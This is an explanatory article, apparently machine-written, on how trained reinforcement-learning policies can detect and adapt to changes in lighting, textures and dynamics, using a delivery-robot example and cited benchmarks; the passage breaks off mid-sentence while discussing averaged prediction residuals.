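# Adapting trained reinforcement-learning policies to changing environments: false alarms and forgetting

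## Trained policies in environments that change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, match drivers with passengers and steer robots. In most of these systems, the agent stops learning before it starts work, but its environment keeps changing, for example when someone replaces a floor covering, a motor wears or the evenings get darker. Behaviour that suited the old conditions may do badly in the new ones. Research on adaptation is about how an agent can notice such a change, update its behaviour and stop updating at the right time, without reacting to changes that make no difference or losing behaviour it will need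 again.

For example, a small delivery robot with a camera and motor-driven wheels might carry parcels along an office corridor. Its engineers train it by day, on bare tiles, with a reward of −1 for every second until delivery and −50 for a collision. Later it encounters dim evening light, then a thin patterned carpet on which the wheels roll just as they did on the tiles, and then a thick carpet that slows them.

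### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each time step the environment is in some state s, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the robot this includes its position, its speed and any obstacles nearby. The robot can't observe the state directly. It receives an observation o, here a camera image and a wheel-speed reading, and chooses an action a, such as a motor setting. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward R(s, a). The function P is called the dynamics of the environment. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) use a separate function x(o | s) for the probability of observation o in state s. Switching off half the lamps in the corridor changes x but not P or R.

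States, actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount factor γ together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path led there. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards:

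Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. The value function V(s) of a policy gives the average return for an agent that starts in s and follows that policy. In a finite Markov decision process at least one policy does as well as or better than every other in every state; such a policy is optimal. If V is its value function, the best action in state s is the one with the largest

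Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The right-hand side contains rewards and dynamics and no term for what the states look like. So a change in P or R can alter the best action, and a change in x alone cannot, as long as the observations still allow the agent to tell the states apart.

Many agents also have a replay buffer and a world model. A replay buffer stores past experience, usually as records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the training procedure samples from it. Balloch's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, gives two reasons for having one: random samples are less correlated than successive moments of experience, and each record can be used more than once. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observations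 and rewards from the present state and action. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, base their robot experiments on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains the policy largely on fifteen-step sequences generated by the world model, so the robot needs much less real driving. Both components reflect the environment that supplied their data. Once the thick carpet is down, a buffer full of experience on tiles holds misleading examples, and a world model fitted to tiles predicts that the robot will be further along the corridor than it is.

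### Why most policies stay fixed after training

The usual model assumes, as Balloch spells out, that the environment is stationary, so P and R never change. Learning then has a natural end, because an optimal policy stays optimal. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the habit of freezing policies "train-then-fix" and trace it partly to this framing. Their examples include TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, the Go program AlphaGo, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor. In each case, engineers trained the policy at length and then held it fixed in use. Behdin and colleagues grant that this worked, because the environments were stable or easy to simulate, or because the period of use was short.

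When those conditions fail, a fixed policy repeats its mistakes. Balloch recalls that researchers found a strategy that beat KataGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo, 14 times out of 15. KataGo did not learn from the defeats because its design gave it no way to.

There is still a good case for fixed policies, because engineers can test one exhaustively, list its failures and state the limits of its performance before release. Those results are much less informative once the policy starts to change. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy in a changing environment either degrades, which is also unsafe, or depends on people to intervene. They cite two commercial systems that keep learning. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from users' reactions in cycles of one and a half to two hours. It came to show 21%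 fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride service Lyft introduced a matching policy that learns from each outcome, and estimated that it increased revenue by over $30 million a year.

These are the companies' own figures, and both systems have advantages that a robot lacks. They receive feedback on an enormous number of decisions, and a single bad one, such as a useless suggestion or a slow pick-up, does little harm. A robot that tries things out among people has less room for error. Behdin and colleagues also restrict their claim to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after release. The corridor robot meets this condition, since a clock and a bump sensor are enough to compute its reward.

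### What can change

The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) lists eight parts of a decision problem that can change, including the meaning of the agent's actions and the length of time it has to act. For a robot with a fixed body and a fixed job, most changes affect the observations, the dynamics, the rewards, or the set of states that the robot reaches.

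Dim light is an appearance change, meaning that it alters what the agent observes but not the dynamics or rewards. The best action at each point in the corridor is the same at nine in the evening as at noon. The robot may still drive badly, because its network maps images to actions and was not trained on dark images. Only its interpretation of the images needs repair. This holds only if the dark images contain enough information to choose the same actions. If the images no longer show whether a glass door is open, the robot should slow down there, so the best policy given its observations has changed. The example assumes that the light is dim but sufficient.

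The patterned carpet is also an appearance change, but it is harder for a novelty-detection system to handle because it is conspicuous and makes no difference to driving. Balloch calls changes that don't alter the best solution "nuisance novelties" and observes that they can disrupt methods that look for any change in the environment, regardless of its effect. Retraining because of the pattern alone may gain nothing and still carries the usual risks.

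The thick carpet is a dynamics change. Suppose the robot can take either the main corridor, which takes 20 seconds on tiles, or a side passage, which takes 30. Leaving discounting and collisions aside, the returns are −20 and −30, so the corridor is better. Thick carpet in the corridor halves the robot's speed there, which lowers the corridor's return to −40 and makes the passage the better route. If the passage took 50 seconds, the corridor would still be the better route, even though each delivery took twice as long as before. A fall in reward is therefore evidence that conditions have got worse, but it doesn't establish whether a better policy exists.

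| New condition | What differs from training | Best action in each state | Likely fault of the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | Images | Unchanged | Misreads dark images |
| Patterned carpet | Images | Unchanged | None, or misreads the pattern |
| Thick carpet | Dynamics, and images too | Changed | Keeps to the slow corridor |

Both the thick and the thin carpet look different from tiles, so an unfamiliar image alone does not distinguish them. The difference shows when the robot drives on them.

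Balloch sorts changes by their effect on the best solution. A "barrier" makes it longer, a "shortcut" makes it shorter, and a "delta" makes it different but equally long. The thick carpet is a barrier. Removing it creates a shortcut, and shortcuts are easy to miss because the old policy works as well as before. A robot that has learned to use the side passage would keep collecting −30 while a −20 route stood open. In one of Balloch's experiments, from 2024, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze where lava that was deadly during training became safe to cross. DreamerV2, a predecessor of DreamerV3, never found the new way across, but WorldCloner, another agent in the comparison, did.

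A reward change alters what counts as success without changing the corridor. For example, the building's manager might decide the robot must be quiet after six o'clock and add a penalty for speed. Behdin and colleagues classify this as "evolving goals" and note that such changes usually come from the people in charge, who could in principle announce them.

The remaining case involves no change in P, R or x. When the thick carpet sends the robot into the side passage, the robot may come out in a lift lobby it rarely visited in training. The optimal policy for the building always included a way to cross this lobby, but the trained policy had too little experience to learn one. Behdin and colleagues treat such newly reached states as inevitable for any agent whose environment is much larger than its capacity. The agent's own actions often lead to these states. Lyft's matching policy, for example,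 moves a driver across town with each assignment, which changes the matches that are possible next. Khetarpal and colleagues call changes "active" if they depend on the agent's actions and "passive" if they happen regardless.

### When and how fast the change comes

The simplest model of a non-stationary environment is a series of stationary ones. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as a family of Markov decision processes with switching times, where the dynamics are P₀ up to time T₀, then P₁ up to T₁, and so on, and the rewards switch in the same way. Each fixed version is called a context, and each switching time a change-point. Khetarpal and colleagues also describe a smooth model, in which the dynamics and rewards may drift at all times but never faster than some constant rate. Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because if the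 environment could change arbitrarily at every step, past experience would give the agent no consistent signal to learn from.

If workmen lay the thick carpet overnight, the change is abrupt. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a study of the same problem in data streams, distinguishes two forms of gradual change. If the workmen lay the carpet strip by strip over a month, the robot alternates between tiles and carpet, and meets carpet more and more often. If the tread on its wheels wears down, the robot passes through many intermediate conditions with no clear boundary between them.

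Dim light is a recurring change, since it comes back every evening. Khetarpal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of recurring changes with a taxi-driving agent that meets different traffic in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. If each update serves only the present period, hours of training on one kind of traffic make the agent perform worse in the others, which is a form of forgetting. An agent that correctly expects each period to return can weight them all appropriately when it updates.

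Some changes are temporary, such as when cleaners put down a rubber mat for ten minutes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls such a change a "blip" and distinguishes it from an outlier, which is a single odd reading. Researchers have disagreed about whether a system should adjust to blips. A system that does may end up performing worse if it fails to recognise that the blip has ended and to restore the old model.

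Old experience therefore misleads an agent after a permanent change but becomes useful again after a recurring one. Run and Ding conclude that any claim about an agent's memory needs one trial in which the agent should discard old experience and another in which it should recover it. An agent that attends only to recent events will do well in the first trial and fail in the second.

### Robustness and adaptation

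Engineers can make the robot's policy robust to carpets by training it beforehand on enough different conditions that it needs no later update. The common technique is domain randomization, which varies friction, lighting and textures from one simulated training run to the next. Alternatively, they can use adaptation, which means updating the policy after the environment changes.

Robustness is simpler to arrange, and it yields a fixed policy that engineers can test. But somebody must think of the right variations, and Balloch adds that in complex environments, covering them sufficiently may take more data and computing time than is available. Robustness can also reduce performance. Suppose the thick carpet is down one day in four and the robot must choose its route without knowing which floor it will meet. The corridor takes 25 seconds on average and the passage 30, so the best fixed choice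 is the corridor, but on carpeted days each trip takes ten seconds longer than it would in the passage.

A policy that can identify the floor it is on avoids this compromise. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any environment with changing dynamics and rewards can be treated as a stationary one with a hidden variable. In the example, the hidden variable is the floor covering, which the robot can identify by rolling slowly for a few metres. Some agents adapt in this way with fixed weights. Their network takes a record of recent experience as input, and its actions change as the record changes. Run and Ding survey these methods, which fall between robustness and adaptation by updating weights. They warn that randomized training does not test this ability. A robot that copes with a new floor at the start of each run may still fail when the floor changes halfway down the corridor and its record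 covers both floors.

The main argument for updating a policy's weights is that it may meet conditions nobody foresaw. Domberg and Schildbach trained a policy for a 1:10 scale model car in simulation, let it adapt to a real track, and then pulled socks over the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by around 20% as the car occasionally spun out in corners. The system resumed training on its own experience, and the policy settled on driving slightly slower, with a slightly lower total reward than before the socks. One car on one track is weak evidence that the method works in general, but it is a real case, like the thick-carpet example, of a changed surface requiring different driving.

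### Three decisions

Adapting a policy requires deciding when to start. Balloch points out that even people who retrain by hand must decide how large a drop in performance should trigger retraining. An automatic system needs a rule for this, and *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) offered an early one, combining a statistical change detector with a learning algorithm and testing them on traffic signals. A more sensitive rule shortens the time the robot spends crawling along the carpet before it adapts, but it also produces more false alarms.

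The next decision is which weights to update, how fast, and on what data. During fine-tuning (the further training of an already trained policy), Domberg and Schildbach keep experience from before the change out of the replay buffer because it may follow different dynamics. For the corridor robot, this would remove the misleading examples from the tiles, but also everything that might help the policy still work on tiles if the carpet is ever removed.

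The system must then decide when to stop training. It can't always wait for the reward to return to its old level, because on the thick carpet the best possible return is −30, below the old −20. Domberg and Schildbach instead look for signs that learning has levelled off, in the reward, the world model's prediction errors and the internal measures of training. Behdin and colleagues would question the need for a final stop, since they hold that the best agents never stop learning when the environment exceeds what the agent can represent and the reward signal continues.

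## Changes in appearance: lighting and textures

After an appearance change, such as the corridor lamps dimming, the robot only needs to adjust how it interprets images, which should take less data than relearning to drive. Whether the adjustment works depends on what information the new images still contain and what training signal the robot has.

### Why the best actions stay the same

An appearance change replaces x(o | s), the probability of image o in hidden state s, with a different function x′(o | s). This does not change the best action in any state, which follows from the earlier formula for Q(s, a).

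The robot still has to infer the state from the image. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) defines a "block" Markov decision process, in which no image can come from two different states, so there is a perfect decoder, a function that returns the state behind each image. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a good decoder reduces the size of the learning problem to the number of hidden states, however many different images there are.

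We can divide the policy into an encoder f, which turns an image into a description of the state, and an action head h, which turns that description into an action. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (2021) uses the same division for agents that get no reward in the new environment. Before the change, the robot in state s computes f(o) = s and acts according to h(s). If the new images also determine the states, through a different encoder f′, then a robot that uses f′ computes f′(o) = s and still acts according to h(s). It takes the same actions in the same states, under the same P and R, so its expected return stays the same and h does not need to change.

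Real encoders turn images into lists of numbers called features, which may differ slightly between two images of the same state. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) proves a version of the result for this case in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recorded actions. Performance is identical if the features in each state have the same distribution before and after the change. Otherwise, the bound on the new error depends on the old error and how much the distributions differ.

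The match has to hold for each state, which is hard to ensure without knowing the states. *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an encoder can map an image to a wrong but plausible state. For example, a faulty encoder might reverse the corridor, so that a robot at the 3-metre mark is placed 3 metres from the far end. If the robot spends equal time in both halves, the overall spread of inferred positions looks normal. The error shows only over time, as the inferred position moves backward while the robot drives forward. Methods that compare whole sequences can catch this.

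A robot that must work both at noon and in the evening can use a single encoder only if no dim image of one state is identical to a bright image of another. If a white wall in the evening gives the same image as a grey door at noon, the robot needs another clue, such as the time, to tell them apart.

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits the mismatch between two environments into an observation term, log x′(o | s) − log x(o | s), and a dynamics term, log P′(s′ | s, a) − log P(s′ | s, a), where P′ is the new dynamics. The dynamics term is zero for dim light, but both terms matter for the thick carpet, so repairing the encoder is not enough there because it removes only the observation term.

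### Why policies trained on pixels fail anyway

Training constrains the encoder only on the images seen during training. Any encoder that recovers the correct state from noon images earns full reward at noon, but many such encoders give nonsense on dim images. *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* (2021) separates features specific to one visual setting, such as the weather, from features common to all settings, and assumes that dynamics and rewards depend only on the common ones. If the weather never varied in training, the reward does not train the network to keep the two apart. For example, if a stain on the tiles always lies beside a doorway, the network can use either as a landmark, but the stain stops working as one once carpet covers it.

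Changes in lighting and texture hurt some policies much more than others. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Such models learn largely from recorded demonstrations, but their encoders face the same difficulty. On simulated arm tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under changed lighting and to 25.3% under changed background textures. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant with an extra camera on the robot's wrist, fell only from 97.1% to 85.8% under changed lighting and to 92.4% under changed textures. Without the wrist camera, its success rate under changed lighting was 68.2%. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrist camera's close view, which room lighting affects less.

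Newer policies do better on this benchmark. The one in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 percentage points when lighting changed and 1.1 when backgrounds changed. Harsher changes still lower success rates. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested two current policies, applying strong blur or fog to every camera partway through a task. Average success fell from 71.5% to 43.9% for SmolVLA and from 81.5% to 58.7% for GR00T N1.7.

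### CRLMaze: learning through a series of appearances

*Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments* (2019), by Lomonaco, Desai and colleagues, introduced CRLMaze, an early benchmark for agents that keep learning as the appearance of their environment changes. It is a maze built on the video game Doom. The agent sees the maze in first person and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It gains 100 points for each column it picks up and loses 200 for each lantern it touches. It trains on three versions of the maze in turn and cannot go back to an earlier one.

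The benchmark has four scenarios. In Texture, the walls change. In Object, the columns and lanterns change shape and colour. In Light, the illumination and the distance at which the view fades to black change. The All scenario combines the other three.

Many methods of the time needed a label to mark when a new task had begun. Lomonaco and colleagues used the agent's own reward instead. Their method tracks the agent's average reward over its last 6 episodes and over its last 50. When the short average falls far enough below the long one (by 80 points in Light and 50 in Texture), the method adds a penalty for changing the weights that had mattered most until then. The agent trains the whole time, so the drop in reward triggers the protection of old behaviour but doesn't control when the agent adapts.

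They compared this with three alternatives: no penalty, a penalty at fixed intervals, and a penalty timed by someone who knows when the maze changes. After each stage of training, they tested the agent on the current maze and the earlier ones. The table gives the average of those scores over ten runs.

| Scenario | No penalty | Fixed intervals | Triggered by reward | Told of each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
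| Light | 124 | 217 | 132 | 182 |
| Texture | 500 | 487 | 576 | 574 |
| Object | 497 | 464 | 691 | 793 |
| All | 326 | 276 | 400 | 464 |
| Average | 362 | 361 | 449 | 503 |

On average, the reward trigger achieved about 60% of the gain from perfect knowledge of the changes, and on Texture it matched that gain. On Light it did little better than training without the penalty. Its agent scored 334 in the first lighting after training there, but −892 in the same lighting after training in the other two. Lomonaco and colleagues attribute the difficulty of Light to the agent's shorter view, so Light changes more than brightness. They also point out that the trigger won't signal a change if reward keeps rising in the new maze while the agent loses its skill in the old one.

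An agent trained on all three versions at once scored far higher than any agent trained on them in sequence. This suggests that the network had enough capacity to handle all three appearances and that learning them one after another lowered the other agents' scores.

### Updating the encoder without reward

The CRLMaze agents kept receiving rewards after every change. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent could adapt without any reward. This question matters even for the corridor robot, which can compute its reward, because losing one point per second gives it very little information about how it is misreading an image.

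Their method relies on a self-supervised task, which is a prediction task whose correct answers are already in the data. For motor control they chose inverse dynamics, which means predicting the action the agent took between two successive images from those images.

1. Engineers divide the network into an encoder, an action head and a prediction head. Both heads take the encoder's features as input.
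2. During training they minimise J + αL, where J is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L is the error of the action prediction and α sets its weight.
3. After release, the robot acts and receives the next image. It knows which action it took, so it can compute L without any reward.
4. It makes one small adjustment to the encoder and the prediction head that reduces L. The action head stays fixed.
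5. The adjusted encoder processes the current image, the action head chooses the next action, and the cycle repeats.

If the robot turns left in dim light and the encoder's features no longer show the turn, the prediction head predicts the wrong action. The update then pushes the encoder towards features that show the turn again. The action head learned from the same features, so it may benefit too. Hansen and colleagues avoided the reverse task, predicting the next features from the action, because an encoder could solve it perfectly by giving every image identical features.

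They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks with randomised colours. In the table, "fixed" is the trained agent without the encoder updates, and "updated" is the same agent with them. The last column gives results for a separate agent that trained on 100 colour schemes and then stayed fixed.

| Task | Original colours, fixed | New colours, fixed | New colours, updated | New colours, randomised training |
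|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 911 | 406 | 468 | 594 |
| Finger, spin | 928 | 757 | 803 | 465 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 919 | 471 | 563 | 470 |
| Cheetah, run | 384 | 121 | 159 | 145 |

The updates raised the average score in all nine tasks, but they recovered only 7% to 27% of the score lost to the new colours. Longer episodes sometimes increased the gain. In the walking task, the updates raised the score by 15% in episodes of normal length and by 44% in episodes ten times as long. With videos as backgrounds, the method beat every alternative in seven of eight tasks, and raised the score in the finger task from 605 to 691.

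Adaptation helped a real robot arm, trained only in simulation, push a cube in unfamiliar conditions. Its success rate rose from 72% to 84% under flashing disco lights and from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the tablecloth result is 22 successes against 16. The tablecloth also increased friction, so that test was not purely visual.

Fine-tuning on rewards still works better than self-supervision when there is enough data. Hansen and colleagues also fine-tuned the walking agent on rewards collected in the environment with new colours. With one episode of data it scored 395, less than the fixed policy scored; with ten episodes it scored 489, and with a hundred, 561. Self-supervision started to help within the first episode.

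Later work gives agents much more time to adapt. In *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained for a million steps in clean scenes, then adapted for 100,000 steps in distracting ones, or 400,000 for the hardest videos. The ball-in-cup agent scored 817 with strongly altered colours and 809 with the hardest videos. The agents and test scenes differ from the earlier ones, so comparing these scores with the earlier 563 gives only a rough idea of progress.

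Lee and colleagues found a training signal for changes that happen mid-task. Their robot-arm policies predict a sequence of future actions, carry out the first part, and then predict a new sequence from a new image, so the rest of the old sequence is normally useless. But if fog appears between two predictions, those unused actions are a plan for the next few moments made from a clear image. The method trains the policy to produce them from the foggy image. The policy then generates a new sequence, whose unused actions become the training target for the next round.

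This raised SmolVLA's average success under blur and fog from 43.9% to 53.2%, and GR00T N1.7's from 58.7% to 66.0%. The updates changed a small set of weights in the part of the network that generates actions, so the repair need not involve changing the image encoder. When Lee and colleagues instead used the policy's current prediction from the foggy image as the target, success fell to 42.9% and 56.8%, slightly below the rates without any update. When the disruption was present from the start, so that no clear-image plan existed, their method made almost no difference. An update can only restore correct behaviour if its target contains some information that the disruption has not corrupted.

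### Prevention by augmentation and randomised rendering

Engineers can also try to make the encoder insensitive to appearance before release. Image augmentation alters the recorded images, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring them, but keeps the recorded actions and rewards. Randomised rendering changes the lamps and textures in a simulated scene before producing the image, so the shadows and reflections match them. This method gives more realistic variety but requires a simulator, whereas augmentation also works on real recordings.

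In the colour experiments, randomised training beat encoder updates on the walking task, by 594 to 468, but lost to them on six of the nine tasks, even though its training colours came from the same family as the test colours. Hansen and colleagues had to narrow the range of training colours because training on the full range failed to converge. Against video backgrounds, an agent trained on random colours usually did worse than one trained without any variation. Randomising also lowered scores in the original scene, from 387 to 195 for the cheetah agent.

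Randomising still requires someone to think of the right variations, and *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) adds that the simulator must also reproduce them faithfully. Prevention and encoder updates can work together. Hansen and colleagues applied random crops during both training and adaptation, and found that the crops made the updates more stable.

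Recent robot studies suggest that what the encoder learns to predict also matters. *CLAP* (2026) tested robot-arm policies with a patterned tablecloth, altered lighting and unfamiliar objects. Its own policy succeeded in 70.0% of trials, compared with 56.7% and 16.7% for two others. The paper suggests that the last policy performed worst because it had learned to reconstruct images, which makes an encoder store visual detail irrelevant to the action.

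Some teams control the scene instead. *SEVO* (2026) notes that well-known robot-learning experiments used tarps to hide the background, and proposes active illumination, in which the robot carries its own light. In a dim corridor, a headlamp may well be cheaper than any of the training methods above.

### Textures that carry information

So far the texture has been irrelevant to the task, but the gloss of ice is a sign that the floor is slippery. Suppose the floor by the entrance is icy on 30% of winter mornings, and the robot loses one point per second and a further 50 points for a collision. Driving fast takes 20 seconds but causes a collision on ice. Driving slowly takes 30 seconds and is always safe. A policy that recognises ice by its gloss can drive slowly only on icy mornings, so it averages 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × (−30) = −23. If engineers randomise gloss independently of friction, they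 train the policy to ignore the cue. It then does best by driving slowly every morning, which scores −30, because driving fast every morning averages −35.

The same loss occurs if cleaners polish the dry floor until it looks like ice. This is by definition an appearance change, because the dynamics have not changed, but the same image could now show either dry floor or ice, which require different speeds. No encoder can tell the two apart from that image, so the robot would have to test its grip.

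Suppose the robot must not cross the yellow tape around a stairwell, and the building's manager replaces it with blue tape. The images still determine the state, so a correct encoder exists. But the tape does not affect how the wheels move the robot, so an inverse-dynamics task provides no training signal for recognising it in its new colour. Hansen and colleagues expected this task to make agents less distracted by objects unrelated to their actions. That would help the robot ignore a poster on the wall, but it would be dangerous if the robot ignored the tape too.

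CRLMaze's Object scenario has the same structure. After training on the first set of objects, the agent with the reward trigger scored −695 and −995 on the other two sets. It could not see which unfamiliar shape earned 100 points and which lost 200. That information has to come from rewards, labels or an announcement.

Coloured light can hide task information too. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested robot arms under lamps that strongly shifted the scene's colours. All the policies did notably worse on two tasks that required picking out particular blocks, whose appearance the lamps had changed.

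### Darkness

If the light is so poor that two states produce the same images, x′(o | s₁) = x′(o | s₂) for every o, then every encoder gives both states the same features, and the policy must treat them alike however it is trained. Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, and success dropped to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the main camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, because the wrist camera supplied information that no encoder could have recovered from the main camera's black frames.

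Lee and colleagues ran into this limit with a real robot arm. Their method raised task progress from 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three tasks and two changes (switching off the room lights and covering a camera with mesh). But with the lights off in a block-stacking task, no method they tried made meaningful progress. When adaptation fails like this, a robot should slow down, stop, or turn on a lamp.

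### When the prediction task improves and control gets worse

Encoder updates reduce the prediction error L, but the engineers want to reduce the control loss J. Let ∇L and ∇J be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the encoder's weights. Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. A small step of size η against ∇L changes L by about −η‖∇L‖², which is never positive, and changes J by about −η ∇J · ∇L. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, ∇J · ∇L is negative, so J rises while L falls.

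In the corridor, the robot could infer its wheel commands from how the floor moves between two images. An update might improve the features that track this motion but degrade the ones that show whether a door is open. L would then improve even though the robot would drive into a closed door.

Something similar may have happened when Hansen and colleagues ran their method in a version of CRLMaze. They used two self-supervised tasks, inverse dynamics and rotation prediction. In rotation prediction, the network has to tell whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Under new lighting, updates based on rotation prediction raised the score from −84 to 312, while those based on inverse dynamics lowered it from 239 to −460. Even in the unchanged training maze, inverse-dynamics updates lowered the score from 585 to −416, while rotation updates lowered it only from 729 to 681.

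Hansen and colleagues suggest that the gradients of the two tasks must agree well enough for the updates to help, and that the rotation task suits navigation because it requires understanding the scene. They do not report the prediction error during these runs, so it is not certain that the error was falling as the scores collapsed. The result shows that a self-supervised task can work well on one kind of problem and ruin a policy on another. Hansen and colleagues had no automatic way to choose the task. Before release, engineers can at least test the updates in the original environment, where they can still measure reward. In the maze, this test would have shown that the inverse-dynamics updates harmed the policy even without a change in lighting or textures.

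## Signals that the environment has changed

A system that adapts only when necessary must infer changes from the agent's rewards, observations and actions. None of these directly measures the environment's dynamics, reward function or appearance, so each responds to some changes and not to others. The table shows how four common signals respond in the corridor robot example. The last column covers the case where workmen remove the thick carpet from the corridor after the robot has permanently switched to the side passage, which opens a shortcut.

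| Signal | Dim light | Patterned carpet | Thick carpet | Carpet removed from the unused corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Only if the robot drives worse | Only if the robot drives worse | Yes | No |
| Errors of a world model that predicts images and motion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disagreement among several models | Yes | Yes | Only because the carpet looks unfamiliar | No |
| Distribution of the robot's states and actions | If it includes images, or if the driving changes | If it includes images, or if the driving changes | Yes | No |

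### Returns

Falling returns are the most direct evidence that a policy has stopped working. A change that doesn't affect performance, such as a patterned carpet that makes no difference to a robot's driving, doesn't lower returns, and engineers usually don't want an alarm for such a change. The reward trigger in CRLMaze relied on falling returns.

Returns often fall some time after the environment changes, so Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) decided against monitoring them in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*. If rewards are sparse, an agent can act for a long time before its return shows a change. In a dangerous setting, the first bad reward may come too late for the agent to recover. If the corridor robot's brakes wear out, for example, the first sign in its returns could be the −50 for a collision.

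Returns also change when the agent's policy changes. Suppose the robot is still learning. Its old policy took the corridor on 90% of trips and the passage on 10%, and its new policy takes each route half the time. On tiles, the average return falls from −21 to −25, although the building has not changed.

In 2020, Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a test that corrects for this. It takes one batch of episodes from each policy and estimates from both batches how a third, reference policy would have performed. To do so, it multiplies returns by the ratio

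ω = Π πref(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ),

which is the probability of the recorded actions under the reference policy divided by their probability under the policy that took them. If the reference policy takes the corridor on 70% of trips, the old batch gives

0.9 × (0.7/0.9) × (−20) + 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) × (−30) = −23,

and the new batch also gives −23. With thick carpet in the corridor, the new batch would instead give 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−30) = −37, and the change of policy can't explain that difference. A statistical test checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance, and CUSUM, a method that accumulates evidence over successive tests, raises the alarm.

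The reference policy has to be close to both of the other policies. Otherwise some ratios become huge and a few episodes dominate the estimate. Canonaco and colleagues showed this on a toy problem in which nothing changed, using a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It raised one 4.6% of the time with the best reference policy and 16.9% of the time with a badly chosen one.

They then tested the full method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and added a growing offset to the velocity partway through. In four set-ups with 50 runs each, the detector raised no false alarms and missed no changes. Its average delay was between 3.7 and 4.8 rounds of learning, or roughly 370 to 480 episodes at 100 episodes per round. The detector was active for only 50 rounds before each change, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence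 that it would avoid them in a system that has to run for months.

The method ignores any change that leaves the agent's performance unchanged, and Canonaco and colleagues consider such changes less important in practice. That is reasonable for the patterned carpet, but when the workmen clear the corridor, the robot keeps missing the faster route.

### Prediction residuals

An agent with a world model can detect many changes sooner, because it can compare each prediction with what then happens. Domberg and Schildbach use the model to predict the next n steps and later compute, for each observed variable x, the mean absolute error

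eₓ(t) = (1/n) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, with i running from 1 to n,

where x̂ is the predicted value and x the actual one. They use the same formula for the reward, and set n to 15.

In the corridor robot example, n = 3 and each step lasts one second. The robot drives at 0.5 metres per second on tiles, so the world model predicts that it will have travelled 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres after one, two and three seconds. On the thick carpet it travels only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 metres. The errors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 metres, and the residual is their average, 0.5 metres. The robot has this evidence of a change after three seconds on the carpet, long before the delivery is late.

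The reward residual, by contrast, is zero in the middle of the corridor, because the model predicts a reward of −1 for each second and the robot receives it. The residual rises only near the end of the trip, when the model predicts a delivery within the next three seconds and the robot is still on its way. Domberg and Schildbach monitor both residuals because the reward may give a sparse or delayed signal, while the observations don't show whether a change affects the task. The patterned carpet, for example, could produce large errors in the predicted images and none in the predicted rewards.

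The method also assumes that the policy is unreliable when the model's error is large, since the policy and the model learned from the same data. This is plausible but not guaranteed. The policy may ignore the part of the image that the model predicts badly, or depend heavily on a small detail that hardly affects the total error.

### Large errors that averages hide

Robots usually observe many variables, and the simplest way to obtain a single number is to average their residuals. This can hide a serious change. Suppose the corridor robot monitors 20 variables, each with a normal residual of 0.02 after scaling to comparable units. A loose wheel then raises the residual of one variable to 0.40. The average becomes

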